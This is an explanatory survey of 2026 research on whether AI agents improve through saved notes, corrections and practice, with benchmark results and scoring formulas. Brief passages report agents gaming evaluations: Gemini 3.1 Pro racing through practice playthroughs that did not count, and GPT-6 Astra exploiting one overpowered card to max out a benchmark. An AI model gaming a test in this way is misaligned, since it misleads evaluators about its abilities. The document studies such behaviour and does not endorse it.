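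The published figures imply that agents that found the right step but not the right cause avoided the mistake only about 21% of the time, compared with 39.6% for agents that had not located the failure. This is a correlation, and mistakes that are easy to locate may also be hard to avoid. But it is plausible that a confident wrong explanation leads an agent to change the wrong thing. A programmer who says "the migration failed because of old data" therefore does the hardest part for the agent, which is diagnosing the cause, whereas "that didn't work" leaves the diagnosis to the agent.

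### Writing the lesson down

An agent may understand a lesson during a session and never save it. In one scenario from Xue and colleagues, an agent had to learn a rule about database migrations. In both learning sessions, it looked through its list of saved procedures but did not add one, so later sessions had nothing to reuse. In a check on procedural tasks, the agent had saved no relevant procedure in two of six cases.

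The wording of a note determines when it applies. A note to reset the database before the March orders migration is too narrow to help in April, and a note to check the state of the environment is so broad that it may not change what the model does.

Huang and colleagues found that narrow lessons can do harm. In the text adventure games, they tested agents in the situation where the failure had occurred and in a different game where a similar mistake was possible. In the different game, an agent with no memory scored 23.9, and every method of learning from the recorded failure scored lower. The agents remembered the particular failure but applied its lesson too rigidly.

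A lesson that suits most tasks can also be wrong for a particular one. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer who asked how much refund to expect for a cancelled order, including shipping. The agent had a saved lesson not to open an order's details when its total was already visible. It followed the lesson and wrongly answered $2,126.32. Without the lesson, it opened the order and found the correct total, $365.42.

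### Finding the note again

*PAST-Bench* put the material needed for its information-gathering tasks in the agent's store beforehand. The agent only had to look there, yet the gains were small for every model.

In one log, an agent had learned that outside observers could appear in a meeting summary but must not receive the source note. When a user later asked it to share a source note with "the people who should receive it", the agent sent the note to all four participants, including an observer, without checking its saved rules.

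Xue and colleagues tried a harness rule that, when a task depends on earlier sessions, blocks the agent from answering until it has checked its stored notes. With MiniMax-M2.7, this raised the gain on information gathering from 0.09 to 0.17, but the score on update tasks fell from 0.62 to 0.37. Evidently, making an agent read its notes more often doesn't help if the notes are old or confusing.

Search also gets harder as experience builds up. In *BenchTrace*, most agents avoided a known mistake much less often when nine other recordings came between the lesson and the test. With those recordings in between, the best method in the text adventures avoided the mistake 36.4% of the time, even though the agent was back in the same situation it had seen before. An agent that works with a programmer for a year would have to search through far more than ten sessions.

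### Notes that are present but make no difference

An agent can have the right note in its context and still act as if the note were absent. In January 2026, Zhao and colleagues tested for this by changing an agent's saved experience and checking whether its results changed too. If the results stayed the same, the agent had probably not relied on the saved content. The study covered four agent designs, 13 models and nine sets of tasks.

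The agents had two kinds of saved experience: step-by-step records of what an agent had seen and done in earlier successful attempts, and short lessons drawn from earlier attempts. The researchers shuffled the steps in the records or swapped in records of unrelated tasks. They damaged the wording of the lessons or replaced them with meaningless symbols or remarks on another subject, such as "Art expresses human creativity and emotion".

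Changing the records usually lowered success rates substantially. On simulated household chores, a team of agents built on Qwen3-235B succeeded 78.4% of the time with its normal experience. Irrelevant records lowered this to 47.8%, but replacing the condensed lessons with symbols lowered it only to 77.6%. With GPT-5.2, shuffling the steps in one set of records lowered success from 75.4% to 47.0%, while changes to the lessons had little consistent effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed much the same pattern.

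The records might have overshadowed the lessons, so the researchers also tested an agent that stored only lessons. Removing the lessons made this agent less successful at web tasks, but replacing them with irrelevant text or symbols mostly did not. The agent seems to have benefited from having some text in that position, whatever its content.

This result could mean that models give too little weight to lessons that would have helped them, or that the lessons contained nothing the models needed. An analysis of the Qwen3 models supports the first explanation. It found that the lessons contributed little to their output, while the record of the current attempt dominated. In support of the second, one lesson told an agent whose searches kept returning the wrong person to add more context to the query, which a capable model would probably do anyway. Replacing a redundant lesson changes nothing,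 even when the model has read it carefully.

The experiment can't fully separate these explanations. The mildest change was a weak test because it replaced only a few words with error codes and left most of the advice readable. But the results show that the number of saved lessons is a poor measure of learning, since an agent can store and retrieve many lessons without acting differently.

They don't show that an agent would ignore a precise rule it could not have guessed, such as one about resetting a test database. The programmer could also save the commands from a migration that worked, including the reset, because the agents used records of success well. She should leave out the failed attempt, because some models would copy it.

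### Replacing a rule that no longer holds

A correction is often meant to replace something the agent has already saved, but if the old note remains, the agent may find that note instead of the correction. Xue and colleagues found that Hermes often kept a correction only in the history of the session where the user made it. In the next session, Hermes read the older note and gave the old answer.

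In the scenario that tested corrected facts, MiniMax-M2.7 scored 0.518 in Hermes with its saved experience, 0.078 lower than without it. The researchers then built a modified version, Hermes+, which replaces the old value with the corrected one at the end of each session and shows the model only the current value in later sessions. The score on corrected facts rose to 0.965, a gain of 0.492 over the same agent without saved experience. The score in a scenario about expired temporary exceptions also rose, from 0.697 to 0.938.

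The benefit did not extend to every kind of update. In one scenario about a revised multi-step procedure, the gain from saved experience fell from 0.017 to −0.127. A new date can replace the old one, but a change to a procedure may affect one step and leave the others valid.

The researchers had tuned Hermes+ on MiniMax-M2.7, and it helped other models less. The average gain on updates rose from 0.29 to 0.33 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but fell from 0.34 to 0.31 for GPT-5.4 and from 0.18 to 0.13 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Clearing out old notes looks worthwhile, but how much it helps depends on how well the model already handles conflicting notes.

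### Agents that improved from corrections

The strongest positive result comes from *Learning on the Job* (2026), in which Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem tested a memory system made by their employer, The Memory Company. In July 2026, they used a benchmark of 97 customer-service tasks at a bank. In each task, the agent talks to a simulated customer, searches about 700 policy documents, and changes records in a database. It succeeds if the database ends up in the correct state.

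Each agent attempted all 97 tasks four times, finishing each round before starting the next. In one version of the test, the agent was told after each attempt only whether it had succeeded. In another, after a failure, it also received the correct sequence of actions and a comparison with its own actions. It then wrote a rule for what to do in that situation, and the software checked that the rule included the exact values that mattered. In later conversations, the agent was reminded to search its saved rules.

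| Model and feedback | Success rate over all attempts | Tasks solved at least once | Solved tasks that it solved again next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, no memory | 6.4% | 13 | not reported |
| Mistral Large, told only the outcome | 10.3% | 16 | 88% |
| Mistral Large, corrected | 17.0% | 32 | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no memory | 24.8% | 40 | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, corrected | 39.7% | 62 | 83% |

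With saved corrections, Mistral Large went from 9 successes in the first round to 23 in the fourth, and Sonnet 5 went from 26 to 48. The agents without memory did not improve. The models' weights stayed the same throughout, so the improvement came from the saved rules.

Many mistakes still came back. Mistral Large never solved 84 of the tasks without memory. With corrections, it solved 22 of these at least once but failed the other 62 on all four attempts, even though it had received the right actions after its failures. Sonnet 5 solved 28 of the 57 tasks that it had never solved without memory. After Mistral Large solved a task it had been corrected on, it failed the same task in the next round about a third of the time.

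The rules that one model wrote also helped the other. Mistral Large succeeded 28.9% of the time with Sonnet's rules, compared with 17.0% while building up its own. Sonnet rose from 24.8% to 31.4% with rules from Mistral, a much weaker model. Each model also attempted tasks that it had never solved alone but the other had solved while learning. With the other's rules, each succeeded in about 31% of these attempts, though for one model there were only seven such tasks.

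This makes it unlikely that the agents were just replaying stored answers. The simulated customer also behaved a little differently each time, so the agents had to recognise when a rule applied. But each task kept the same underlying problem and solution, which made the test much easier than most work.

### Why the results differ

The successful agents in *Learning on the Job* had help at several of the stages. The correction identified the mistake, the comparison showed where it happened, a fixed format controlled the wording, and a reminder prompted the search. The feedback contained no errors, and the old rules never went out of date. The rules also supplied bank policy that the models did not know, whereas the agents in the study by Zhao and colleagues had general advice that they could lose with little effect.

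Most importantly, the same tasks came back in later rounds. By the time an agent reached the last tasks in the first round, it had saved lessons from most of the others, yet its success rate in that round was about the same as without memory. Tablan and colleagues suggest that each task depended on its own rule, so lessons from one helped little with another.

Tests in which each task is new have found smaller benefits. *MemoryBench* (Ai, Tang and colleagues, 2025) used a model to play users who commented on an AI system's answers, then tested the system on different tasks from the same datasets. The 11 datasets included legal, academic and creative writing tasks. With small open models, none of the three dedicated memory systems tested did consistently better than a simple search through the old conversations and feedback.

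Ai and colleagues think this is partly because those systems store feedback in the same way as facts. A complaint that a summary was too long is a fact about one summary, and it helps with the next one only if the system turns it into a rule about length. The test measured general quality and did not count repeated mistakes, so it can't show how often a specific complaint had to be repeated.

The newest evidence is also the least encouraging. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (Tan, Li and colleagues, November 2026) tested a small Google model, Gemma4-E4B, on a series of 1,800 AI research tasks and another of 2,000 office tasks. The tasks in each series required overlapping skills, but the model attempted each task only once and received one piece of feedback on it, much as it would from a busy user.

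When the agent turned this feedback into written skills, its average score over the series was 1.07 points out of 100 lower on research and 6.50 lower on office work than with no learning. Retrieving successful past cases raised the scores by 2.49 points on research and 0.92 on office work, which fits the earlier finding that agents use records better than condensed lessons. On a separate set of research tasks after the series ended, however, the written skills raised the score from 21.3 to 26.9.

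Tan and colleagues found that small models seldom opened their saved skills, and had trouble carrying them out even when the harness put the full text in the context. Larger models may do better at both. Sonnet 5 made better use of corrections than Mistral Large. None of these tests included the strongest models of late 2026.

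## Do models get better at an unfamiliar task with practice?

Saved notes helped most in the tests where someone had told the agent what it should have done. A person learning a new game usually gets less help. She loses, works out why and plays differently next time. Epoch AI's EBR-bench tests this kind of learning with the board game Earthborne Rangers.

Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* tests models on a game in which the player explores a wilderness, using cards to overcome obstacles and complete missions. It describes the game as obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised it. The game also needs very little spatial reasoning, so poor vision should not hold a model back. The test covers the first five in-game days, in which a player can complete up to 21 objectives. An experienced person takes two to four hours to play them.

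The model plays these five days repeatedly. It has the rulebook, a tool for looking up cards, a map and a folder for notes. A single playthrough triggers compaction several times, so the model can carry lessons forward only through its notes and the summaries that compaction produces.

### Flat scores in July 2026

Epoch AI published the first results on 1 July 2026, in *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice*. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 played the game up to 30 times and were told that only the final fifth of their playthroughs would count. Their scores stayed roughly flat, far below the 20 objectives that one experienced human player had completed. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 outscored GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 only because they started higher.

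The models' main tactical weakness was a mechanic called fatigue. Hazards remove cards from the player's 24-card deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round this way and a player who acts at random loses 3.5. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both lost 2.1. Epoch AI's estimates of how long a day lasts fit the formula

rounds per day = 24 / (1 + *f*),

where *f* is the fatigue per round and the 1 presumably stands for a card that the player draws each round anyway. An expert therefore gets 15 rounds a day and these models got 7.7, about half as much time to work on objectives. The models often chased objectives without first dealing with the creatures and obstacles that were wearing them down, and practice did not cure them of it.

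The models also experimented very little. Players build a new deck before each playthrough, and the strongest deck may allow twice the score of the weakest. The main choices alone (four backgrounds, four specialties and two roles) give 32 types of deck. Every model that Epoch AI examined used a single type in at least half of its practice playthroughs, and at least one never tried a second. Opus 4.8 tried only a fifth to a quarter as many decks as the older Opus 4.1 and GPT-5.2. Gemini 3.1 Pro ended practice playthroughs 21 to 24 as fast as it could to reach the ones that counted.

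A better note-taking system would not make up for this lack of experimentation, because an agent that always plays the same deck never finds out whether another deck is better.

Poor notes could still have been part of the problem, so Epoch AI also gave the models a strategy guide with all the advice that one experienced player could think of. With the guide, the models completed 2 to 3.5 more objectives. Epoch AI considered this modest for something close to an answer sheet, and concluded that models remain fairly limited by what their training covers. It later wrote a better guide, with a specific deck and explicit steps, and the improvement was larger, so some of the original shortfall came from the first guide.

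### Ten playthroughs against two

At launch, Epoch AI had run each model only one to three times. On 27 July it moved to at least ten runs per model and began to score each run by the better of its last two playthroughs. It also introduced the ablated learning score, which is

the score of a ten-playthrough run − the score of a run with only two playthroughs.

In the two-playthrough run, the agent knows from the start that both attempts count. Each run's score is the better of two attempts, so luck affects both similarly. Subtracting one score from the other removes much of the advantage of existing skill, as the gain formula in Continual Learning Bench does. The short run is not fully stateless, because the agent can use notes from its first playthrough in its second. The difference therefore measures what eight playthroughs of practice add.

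Comparing early and late playthroughs in the same run would be simpler but less reliable, because an agent that knows its early playthroughs don't count may use them to try odd strategies. Its low early scores could then be mistaken for a sign of inexperience.

The harness affected scores about as much as practice did. In August, Epoch AI compared compacting the context at 250,000 tokens with compacting it when it was about 90% full. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher with the earlier compaction, while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. Those differences amount to about 2.8 and 2.5 of the 21 objectives. Testing a model at the wrong setting could therefore hide any gain from practice.

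### Fifteen people play the same game

The expert score of 20 came from one person's recollection of a recent game. For a proper baseline, Epoch AI recruited 15 people through its benchmark developers' personal and professional networks, and they played between 15 July and 15 August. Their experience with games in general and with this one varied. They received $30 an hour for up to 60 hours, plus a 25% bonus for completing at least 10 objectives or 50% for at least 15. They used a text interface built on the same game engine as the agents' interface. They had ten playthroughs, and only the last two were scored. Epoch AI excluded two people who dropped out early from the results. The best player completed all 21 objectives.

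People can't forget eight games and start again, so Epoch AI couldn't measure their learning the way it did for the models. It could have given a second group only two playthroughs, but there were so few people that the groups would have been tiny. Instead, it subtracted the better of each person's first two scores from the better of their scores in the two games that counted. This comparison of early and late games, which Epoch AI avoided for the models, may exaggerate how much people learned. Epoch AI read through the human games and found nobody who had treated the early ones as throwaways.

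People also improved faster than agents in a separate experiment. *Guo ら* (Fukai, 2026), a digest on a Japanese puzzle-game site, describes an August preprint by Yingying Guo and four colleagues. In the experiment, 32 students played 709 matches of three competitive games, and four kinds of self-improving agent played and were assessed on the same measures. The researchers measured how players chose their moves rather than how often they won. The students mostly shifted from choosing moves with the highest immediate reward towards planning ahead. On a measure specific to each game, 11 of 12 students improved in one game, 10 of 11 in another and 8 of 9 in the third.

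The agents improved briefly and unevenly. They reflected on their games, but Guo and colleagues identify the main limit as turning those reflections into lasting changes in behaviour. This matches Zhao and colleagues' results with saved lessons.

### What the auditors criticised

Epoch AI also commissioned an audit from Generality Labs, which reviewed the original version of the benchmark at the end of July. The auditors praised the game as a test of play but thought the set-up made it hard for models to show learning. The agents' notes contained contradictions and were full of anecdotes instead of long-term strategy. The auditors recommended that Epoch AI make agents reorganise their notes regularly, warn them before compaction, and time compaction for natural breaks in the game. They also suggested many more playthroughs, and runs without notes or compaction to isolate what each contributed.

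Epoch AI replied in October. It had already added the two-playthrough runs, which it offered as an approximation of runs without notes, since a model could hardly finish a playthrough without compaction. It had tried 18 playthroughs and dropped them in September because the extra practice had little effect. It declined to help agents with notes or compaction because coping with both is part of what it wants to measure. But it accepted that the benchmark probably doesn't measure the most that models could learn.

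Both sides have a point. Epoch AI's version is closer to what a programmer will get if she installs an agent and leaves its settings alone, while a company that can build its own harness would learn more from the auditors' version. The distinction mattered in July because a flat score under Epoch AI's conditions could not show that a model was unable to learn under better conditions.

### One overpowered card

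GPT-6 Astra changed the results in September by completing all 21 objectives in more than half of its attempts, according to Epoch AI's page for Benjamin Ou, one of the benchmark's developers, which summarizes the organization's 7 October update. It did this by exploiting a single card that let it bypass much of the game, including managing fatigue and travel. Earlier models had played the card without discovering how powerful it could be.

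Epoch AI banned the card on 22 September because it wanted to measure learning across the whole game rather than the discovery of a single trick. It considered Astra's approach legitimate, and the best human player had used the card too. Epoch AI also checked that the ban did not significantly affect several other leading models.

One argument against the ban is that a good player is supposed to discover strong cards. The ban also makes the comparison with people less fair, because current models play without the card, which was available when the human baseline was set.

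Even a perfect score doesn't show whether Astra worked out the trick over eight practice playthroughs or noticed it when it first read the cards. New models are also getting better at such games without any practice effect. *AI systems are improving rapidly at Slay the Spire and its sequel* (Chen, 2026) reports that frontier models went within months from barely beating that card game to winning over 90% of the time at its easiest setting. Such progress raises the scores of short runs as well as long ones, so the ablated score is more informative here than the leaderboard.

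### The first substantial gains

Models' learning scores have also risen. At the time of the audit, they were negative or within the margin of error of zero. By October, in one experimental setting, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two, and other frontier models gained between two and three. Epoch AI says that more capable models also take better notes.

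In the newest analysis, *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou identifies Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November 2026, according to Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief*, so this result is at most a few weeks old.

The statement "the first" seems to conflict with Opus 5.5's gain of five objectives. The October gain may have come from a special setting, since Epoch AI also runs models with the card allowed and with several agents playing at once. Gains of two or three objectives may not count as substantial.

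The gap between models and people depends on how Epoch AI computes human learning. If it still subtracts people's early scores from their late ones, the human figure is probably too high, because people's first playthroughs did not count and anyone who discovered the powerful card during practice could use it at the end. However, participants who already knew the game had less left to learn. "Almost as much as humans" is a rough comparison in any case, because only 13 people took part. The evidence for the change since July is stronger, because it compares models with shorter runs of themselves.

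### Twelve hours on one task

A week after Epoch AI reported flat scores, *EdgeBench* (2026) reached a much more optimistic conclusion using two of the same models. The paper, from the Chinese technology company ByteDance's AI research group, Seed, gave agents at least 12 hours on each of 134 tasks, including large software projects, scientific data analysis, optimisation puzzles, office work, machine-checked proofs and games. Human experts put an average of 57.2 hours into each task.

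An agent can test its work locally as often as it likes. It can also submit the work to a judge, software that scores it against hidden tests or criteria and returns a result or a critique. The researchers ran five models three times on each task and recorded the best score each run had achieved so far. Averaged over all the tasks, these scores followed a smooth curve,

*S*(*t*) = *M* / (1 + (*h*/*t*)ᵝ),

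where *t* is the time spent, *M* the ceiling that the score approaches, *h* the time at which it reaches half of that ceiling, and β the steepness of the rise. The researchers call this a log-sigmoid, because it is S-shaped when time is on a logarithmic scale. It explained 99.8% of the variation in the averages.

Claude Opus 4.8, the best of the five models, averaged 39.0 points out of 100 after 2 hours, 45.7 after 4 and 51.3 after 12. Fitting the curve to those three scores gives a ceiling of about 54 points, a halfway time of about 50 minutes and a β of about 1.06. The fitted curve predicts 49.8 points at 8 hours, the same score the researchers measured. It also predicts that another 12 hours would add only about 1.5 points.

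ByteDance Seed explains the shape by treating a task as a network of small achievements, each of which makes others easier to reach. Let *x* be the share achieved so far. Progress is slow at the start, when there is little to build on, and slow again at the end, when little is left. If the achievements are well enough connected, the rate of progress is proportional to *x*(1 − *x*). The researchers also assume that each step up in difficulty multiplies the amount an agent has to search, so what counts is the logarithm of time. Together these give

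d*x* / d(log *t*) = β*x*(1 − *x*),

and solving that equation produces the log-sigmoid.

### How much of the curve is learning?

A curve of best scores can only go up, even if the agent learns nothing. Suppose an agent has a constant chance *r* per hour of stumbling on the solution to an all-or-nothing task. The probability that it has succeeded by time *t* is 1 − exp(−*rt*). Some tasks are easier than others, so *r* varies. If it follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/*h*, the average success rate over all tasks is

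*t* / (*t* + *h*) = 1 / (1 + *h*/*t*),

which is a log-sigmoid with β equal to 1, very close to the value for Opus 4.8. Blind search can therefore produce the same curve as learning, and an excellent fit is no evidence of either. Other S-shaped curves also fit nearly as well. The typical error was 0.390 points for the log-sigmoid and between 0.398 and 0.404 for three alternatives.

Repeated attempts alone could explain a rising score, so the researchers tested this on 17 tasks. Opus 4.8 either worked continuously for 12 hours or made six separate two-hour attempts, each starting from nothing, with only the best result counted. The continuous run scored 43.0 points and the separate attempts scored 36.1, so experience added 6.9 points. Restarts alone reached 84% of the continuous run's score.

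The agent could also learn within each two-hour attempt, so the 16% of the score may leave out some of its learning. The 6.9 points also include more than learning, because the continuous run kept its files and could finish a long program or proof that a two-hour attempt had to abandon. Those files could give an agent a head start even if it remembered nothing about them. Giving a fresh agent the files without the history, or the notes without the files, would help separate the effect of saved work from that of acquired knowledge.

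In one detailed log, the improvement does look like more than lucky search, because the agent used feedback to decide what to work on. The agent, running GPT-5.5, tried to reproduce the published analysis of a gravitational wave from the raw detector data. Only 27 of its 224 submissions improved its best score by at least a tenth of a point. But when the judge's breakdown showed that its weakest part was the motion of the wave's source, the agent concentrated on that part and raised its score from 64.2 to 89.0 in 17 submissions over about an hour. It later kept the parts that worked and repaired the rest. Over the whole run, its total score rose from 42.8 to 67.0.

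*EdgeBench* also reports that frontier models' learning speed doubles about every three months. The researchers chose 18 tasks on which models scored similarly at the first attempt, about 7 points on average, and measured how much the scores improved over two hours. This improvement grew roughly eightfold between GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Newer models did not consistently submit more often, but more of their submissions beat the previous best.

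Equal first scores only weakly control for ability. On a hard task, almost any model's first draft may score close to zero, and a more capable model will then pull ahead because it is better at the work. The two-hour gain therefore mixes ability with learning from feedback, and there was no memoryless control for each model to separate the two. The trend does show that agents make much better use of two hours than earlier ones did, which matters in practice whatever the cause. It can't continue for long on this 100-point scale, because an agent that starts at 7 points can gain at most 93.

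Differences in design explain much of the contrast between *EdgeBench* and EBR-bench. In *EdgeBench*, an agent mostly improves one piece of work, and all its progress is saved in its files. In EBR-bench, each playthrough starts over, and the agent keeps only its summaries and its notes on how to play. The July results are consistent with agents that could build on their work for hours but could barely use that experience to do better when starting over. *EdgeBench* doesn't test whether an agent that has spent 12 hours on one task does better at the next.

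It also lacks a human learning curve. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had measured one on machine-learning research tasks for its 2024 *AI R&D Evaluation Report*. With two hours in total, the best agents scored four times as high as human experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours, divided among several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent. Those models are long out of date. Giving today's agents and people the same amounts of time would show whether agents still gain less from extra hours.

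### When a model loses its own reasoning

How much an agent seems to learn can depend heavily on what the harness preserves from one step to the next. The clearest demonstration comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover by playing. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test, compares two harnesses in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard one carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The other, adapted to OpenAI's models, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts the conversation when it gets long.

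| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the standard harness, Astra did best when it reasoned the most, but with the adapted harness it solved nearly everything at any reasoning setting. At maximum effort, the run with the adapted harness cost about $17,000 instead of $26,000, presumably because the model did not have to work out the same things repeatedly. In that run, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

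The adapted harness both preserves the model's reasoning and keeps more of the conversation, so the comparison can't show that preserved reasoning alone made the difference. In the bottom row of the table, the score rose from 35.2% to 96.7% with reasoning effort set to none, when the model should have had little hidden reasoning to preserve. Keeping more of the conversation therefore probably accounts for a good part of the improvement.

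Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose again in November. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard harness and 100% with an adapted one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* gives 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 with the standard harness. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* reported that frontier models scored below 1% when the test launched in March.

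These gains in working out unfamiliar rules are very fast, though the rules are fixed and each game is short. So if a programmer's agent keeps rediscovering the same facts about her database within a session, she should check what her harness discards between requests before concluding that the model can't learn them.

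## Do agents improve over a series of related work assignments?

Most jobs consist of related but different assignments, unlike a game, where an agent meets the same rules every time. A worker therefore also has to recognise when a lesson from one assignment applies to another. Suppose the programmer next asks the agent to load a million sample orders into the test database and measure how fast a search page responds. Her rule about resetting the database applies here too, because leftover data would distort the timing. But the rule is in a note about migrations, which an agent looking for advice on page speed may never open.

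*Evo-Memory* (Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes recalling a fact from reusing experience. A model that has solved 2*x*² + 3*x* − 1 = 0 can recall the two solutions if it sees the same equation again, but to solve a different one it needs to reuse the quadratic formula. Wei and colleagues turned ten existing test sets into series of tasks and found that showing a model similar past tasks worked better than several more elaborate memory systems. In some of these sets, such as the AIME competition, the questions have little in common that an agent could learn, which is a weakness Asawa and colleagues set out to avoid.

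Early agents already had trouble applying what they learned to new tasks and environments. *CLIN* (2023) describes an agent that saved lessons from science tasks in a simulated world. When the agent repeated a task, it beat an earlier learning agent by 23 points. Its saved lessons improved its first attempt by only 4 points in a new environment and by 13 on a new task. These gains are only roughly comparable, because the 23-point figure has a different baseline.

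### A five-level exam

*Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026) tests agents on a much larger set of professional work. More than 50 experts wrote its 120 tasks, which cover 89 roles in fields such as finance, law and engineering. Each task has five levels, each a different assignment in the same role, and an agent must pass one level to unlock the next. The agent works with real files and 19 simulated applications, including email and Slack. Its weights stay fixed, but its harness keeps notes and skills from one task to the next.

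In one task, the agent works for a team whose chip contains an old version of Ibex, an open-source processor core:

| Level | Assignment | Earlier work it draws on | Checklist items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compare the old core with the latest version and find which bug fixes affect the chip | None | 25 |
| 2 | Measure when the chip's instruction counter gives wrong readings, and explain why | The list of fixes | 26 |
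| 3 | Adapt the fixes to the old core and show that nothing else changed | A finding that one fix needs a signal the old core lacks, and the counter tests | 28 |
| 4 | Show which security fixes matter and get the core ready for approval | The list of fixes and the patches | 32 |
| 5 | Write notices of known faults for customers who bought two earlier chips | The counter and security tests | 36 |

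The researchers ran 17 combinations of model and harness through the exam twice. In the first run, the agent could submit only once per level. In the second, it could revise a failed submission once, after being told which section of the checklist it had failed in but not which item.

Feedback and revision raised the share of levels passed by a median of 5.3 percentage points. The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, went from 42.2% to 47.7% and finished all five levels in 28 of the 120 tasks (23.3%). Claude Sonnet 5 gained more, rising from 27.0% to 40.2%, and the number of tasks it finished rose from 8 to 23. DeepSeek V4 Pro in the OpenClaw harness scored 1.3 points lower with the extra submission. An extra submission should not lower a score, so random variation may account for a point or more of any of these changes.

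The gain mostly measures uptake, because the agent resubmits the assignment it has just failed. It can include some transfer, if the feedback also helped the agent at a later level, but the two runs can't show how much.

### Poor learning or hard tasks?

A submission passes only if it meets every item on the checklist, and levels that the agent never reaches count as failed. These rules alone can produce low scores. Suppose an agent learns nothing from one level to the next, and meets each item with probability *q*, independently of the others. Its chance of clearing the first *k* levels is then

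*q* raised to the power *n*₁ + … + *n*ₖ,

where *n*ᵢ is the number of items at level *i*. The average checklist grows from about 19 items at level 1 to 37 at level 5, for a total of 134. With *q* = 0.99, the results look much like those of the best system:

| Levels cleared | Calculated, with no learning | Claude Opus 5, with one revision |
|---|---|---|
| First | 83% | 86% |
| First two | 66% | 57% |
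| First three | 51% | 39% |
| First four | 38% | 33% |
| All five | 26% | 23% |

Real items are not independent, since one wrong number can fail several of them, and some tasks are much harder than others. Still, an agent that got 99% of the details right and learned nothing could score about as well as Opus 5, and so could an agent that was worse at the work but learned a good deal. A completion rate of 47.7% is therefore poor evidence of whether an agent learned.

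Grading errors would lower the scores further. The AI grader agreed with human graders on 96.9% of items in a sample. If it wrongly failed 1% of the items that an agent had met, a flawless submission with 27 items, the average for a level, would fail about a quarter of the time.

One pattern in the results looks like learning but could occur without it. Among tasks that had passed level 1, the median system passed level 2 in 55% of cases. This figure rose at every step, reaching 80% for level 5 among tasks that had passed level 4. The researchers point out that only the tasks that suit an agent best reach the later levels.

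They also say that measuring learning would require a matching run in which the harness is reset before each task, which they have not reported. Resetting it between levels of a task would also help. The exam can start at any level with the earlier files supplied, so a fresh agent could attempt level 4 of the chip task with the correct patches but no memory of making them. If it did as well as an agent that had completed the earlier levels, then the experienced agent would have gained little from those levels except the files.

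*MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on tasks in which each step depends on earlier ones. One agent had bought a compact soundbar and needed a matching television mount. Its memory search returned the rules on which mounts suit which soundbars but not the record of the purchase, so it chose the wrong mount. An agent with the full history in context chose correctly.

But having the right information was often not enough. When He and colleagues supplied the correct results of all earlier steps and a short account of how to reach them, success on mathematics rose from 26% to 42%. Success rose only from 0% to 5% on planning trips for groups, and from 1% to under 3% on shopping. The main obstacle in travel and shopping seems to have been the difficulty of the tasks themselves. *Harness the Memory* (2026) later ran the travel tasks with a small model, and scores with every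 type of memory were between 2.6% and 4.0% of the partial credit. The tasks were too hard for the model to show which types of memory were better.

### The same agents with and without earlier assignments

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) includes the comparison that the exam lacks. Five agents worked through series of three to five related machine-learning problems, usually with 30 minutes per problem. In the stateful runs, the agent kept its conversation and files from one problem to the next.

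Some problems tested whether the agent checked that an old lesson still applied. In one series, the agent had to find the equation behind each set of noisy data, and a suitable change of variables simplified most of the equations. One equation lacked the symmetry that had made this work, so an agent that automatically changed variables would get it wrong.

An agent could submit many solutions to each problem. The researchers scored its efficiency as

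*U* = (1/*B*) ∫₀ᴮ *r*(*t*) d*t*,

where *B* is the time allowed and *r*(*t*) is the best score on hidden test data up to time *t*, counted as zero until the first working solution. A good solution therefore adds more to *U* the earlier it comes.

All five agents were more efficient when they had their earlier experience, by between 3.0 points out of 100 for GPT-5.4 and 21.3 for Kimi K3. But the experience mostly helped them work faster. A quarter of the way through the allotted time, runs with earlier experience led runs without it by an average of 24.0 points. By the deadline the average lead was 1.2 points, and only two of the five agents were still doing better with experience than without it.

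Part of the early lead comes from the scoring, because a stateless agent scores zero until it has a working solution. Kimi K3 produced its first working solution 9.2 minutes sooner with experience, a large part of a 30-minute problem. Code left over from the previous problem could explain much of the time saved. Qin and colleagues also tested the effect of written insights alone, giving agents relevant insights, shuffled ones or none. The relevant insights changed how agents began and what they tried, but did not consistently improve the final result.

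Most of these figures come from a single pair of runs each. Across three repeats of the comparison for GPT-5.6 Sol, the efficiency gain varied by up to 7.1 points, more than the model's average gain of 6.1.

These results suggest that an agent with a history of related work might give the programmer a usable first draft sooner. If she can wait half an hour, an agent without that history may do just as well.

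### A worked procedure or only the answer

Improvement also depends on how much of the solution a model sees. In *AHABENCH*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave seven models a programming problem and then the same problem with different inputs. They tested each model twice, once after showing it only the correct answer to the first problem and once after also showing it an explanation and working code. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 94% of the new problems with the explanation and code, and 6% with only the answer. For the other models, the difference was between 32 and 90 percentage points.

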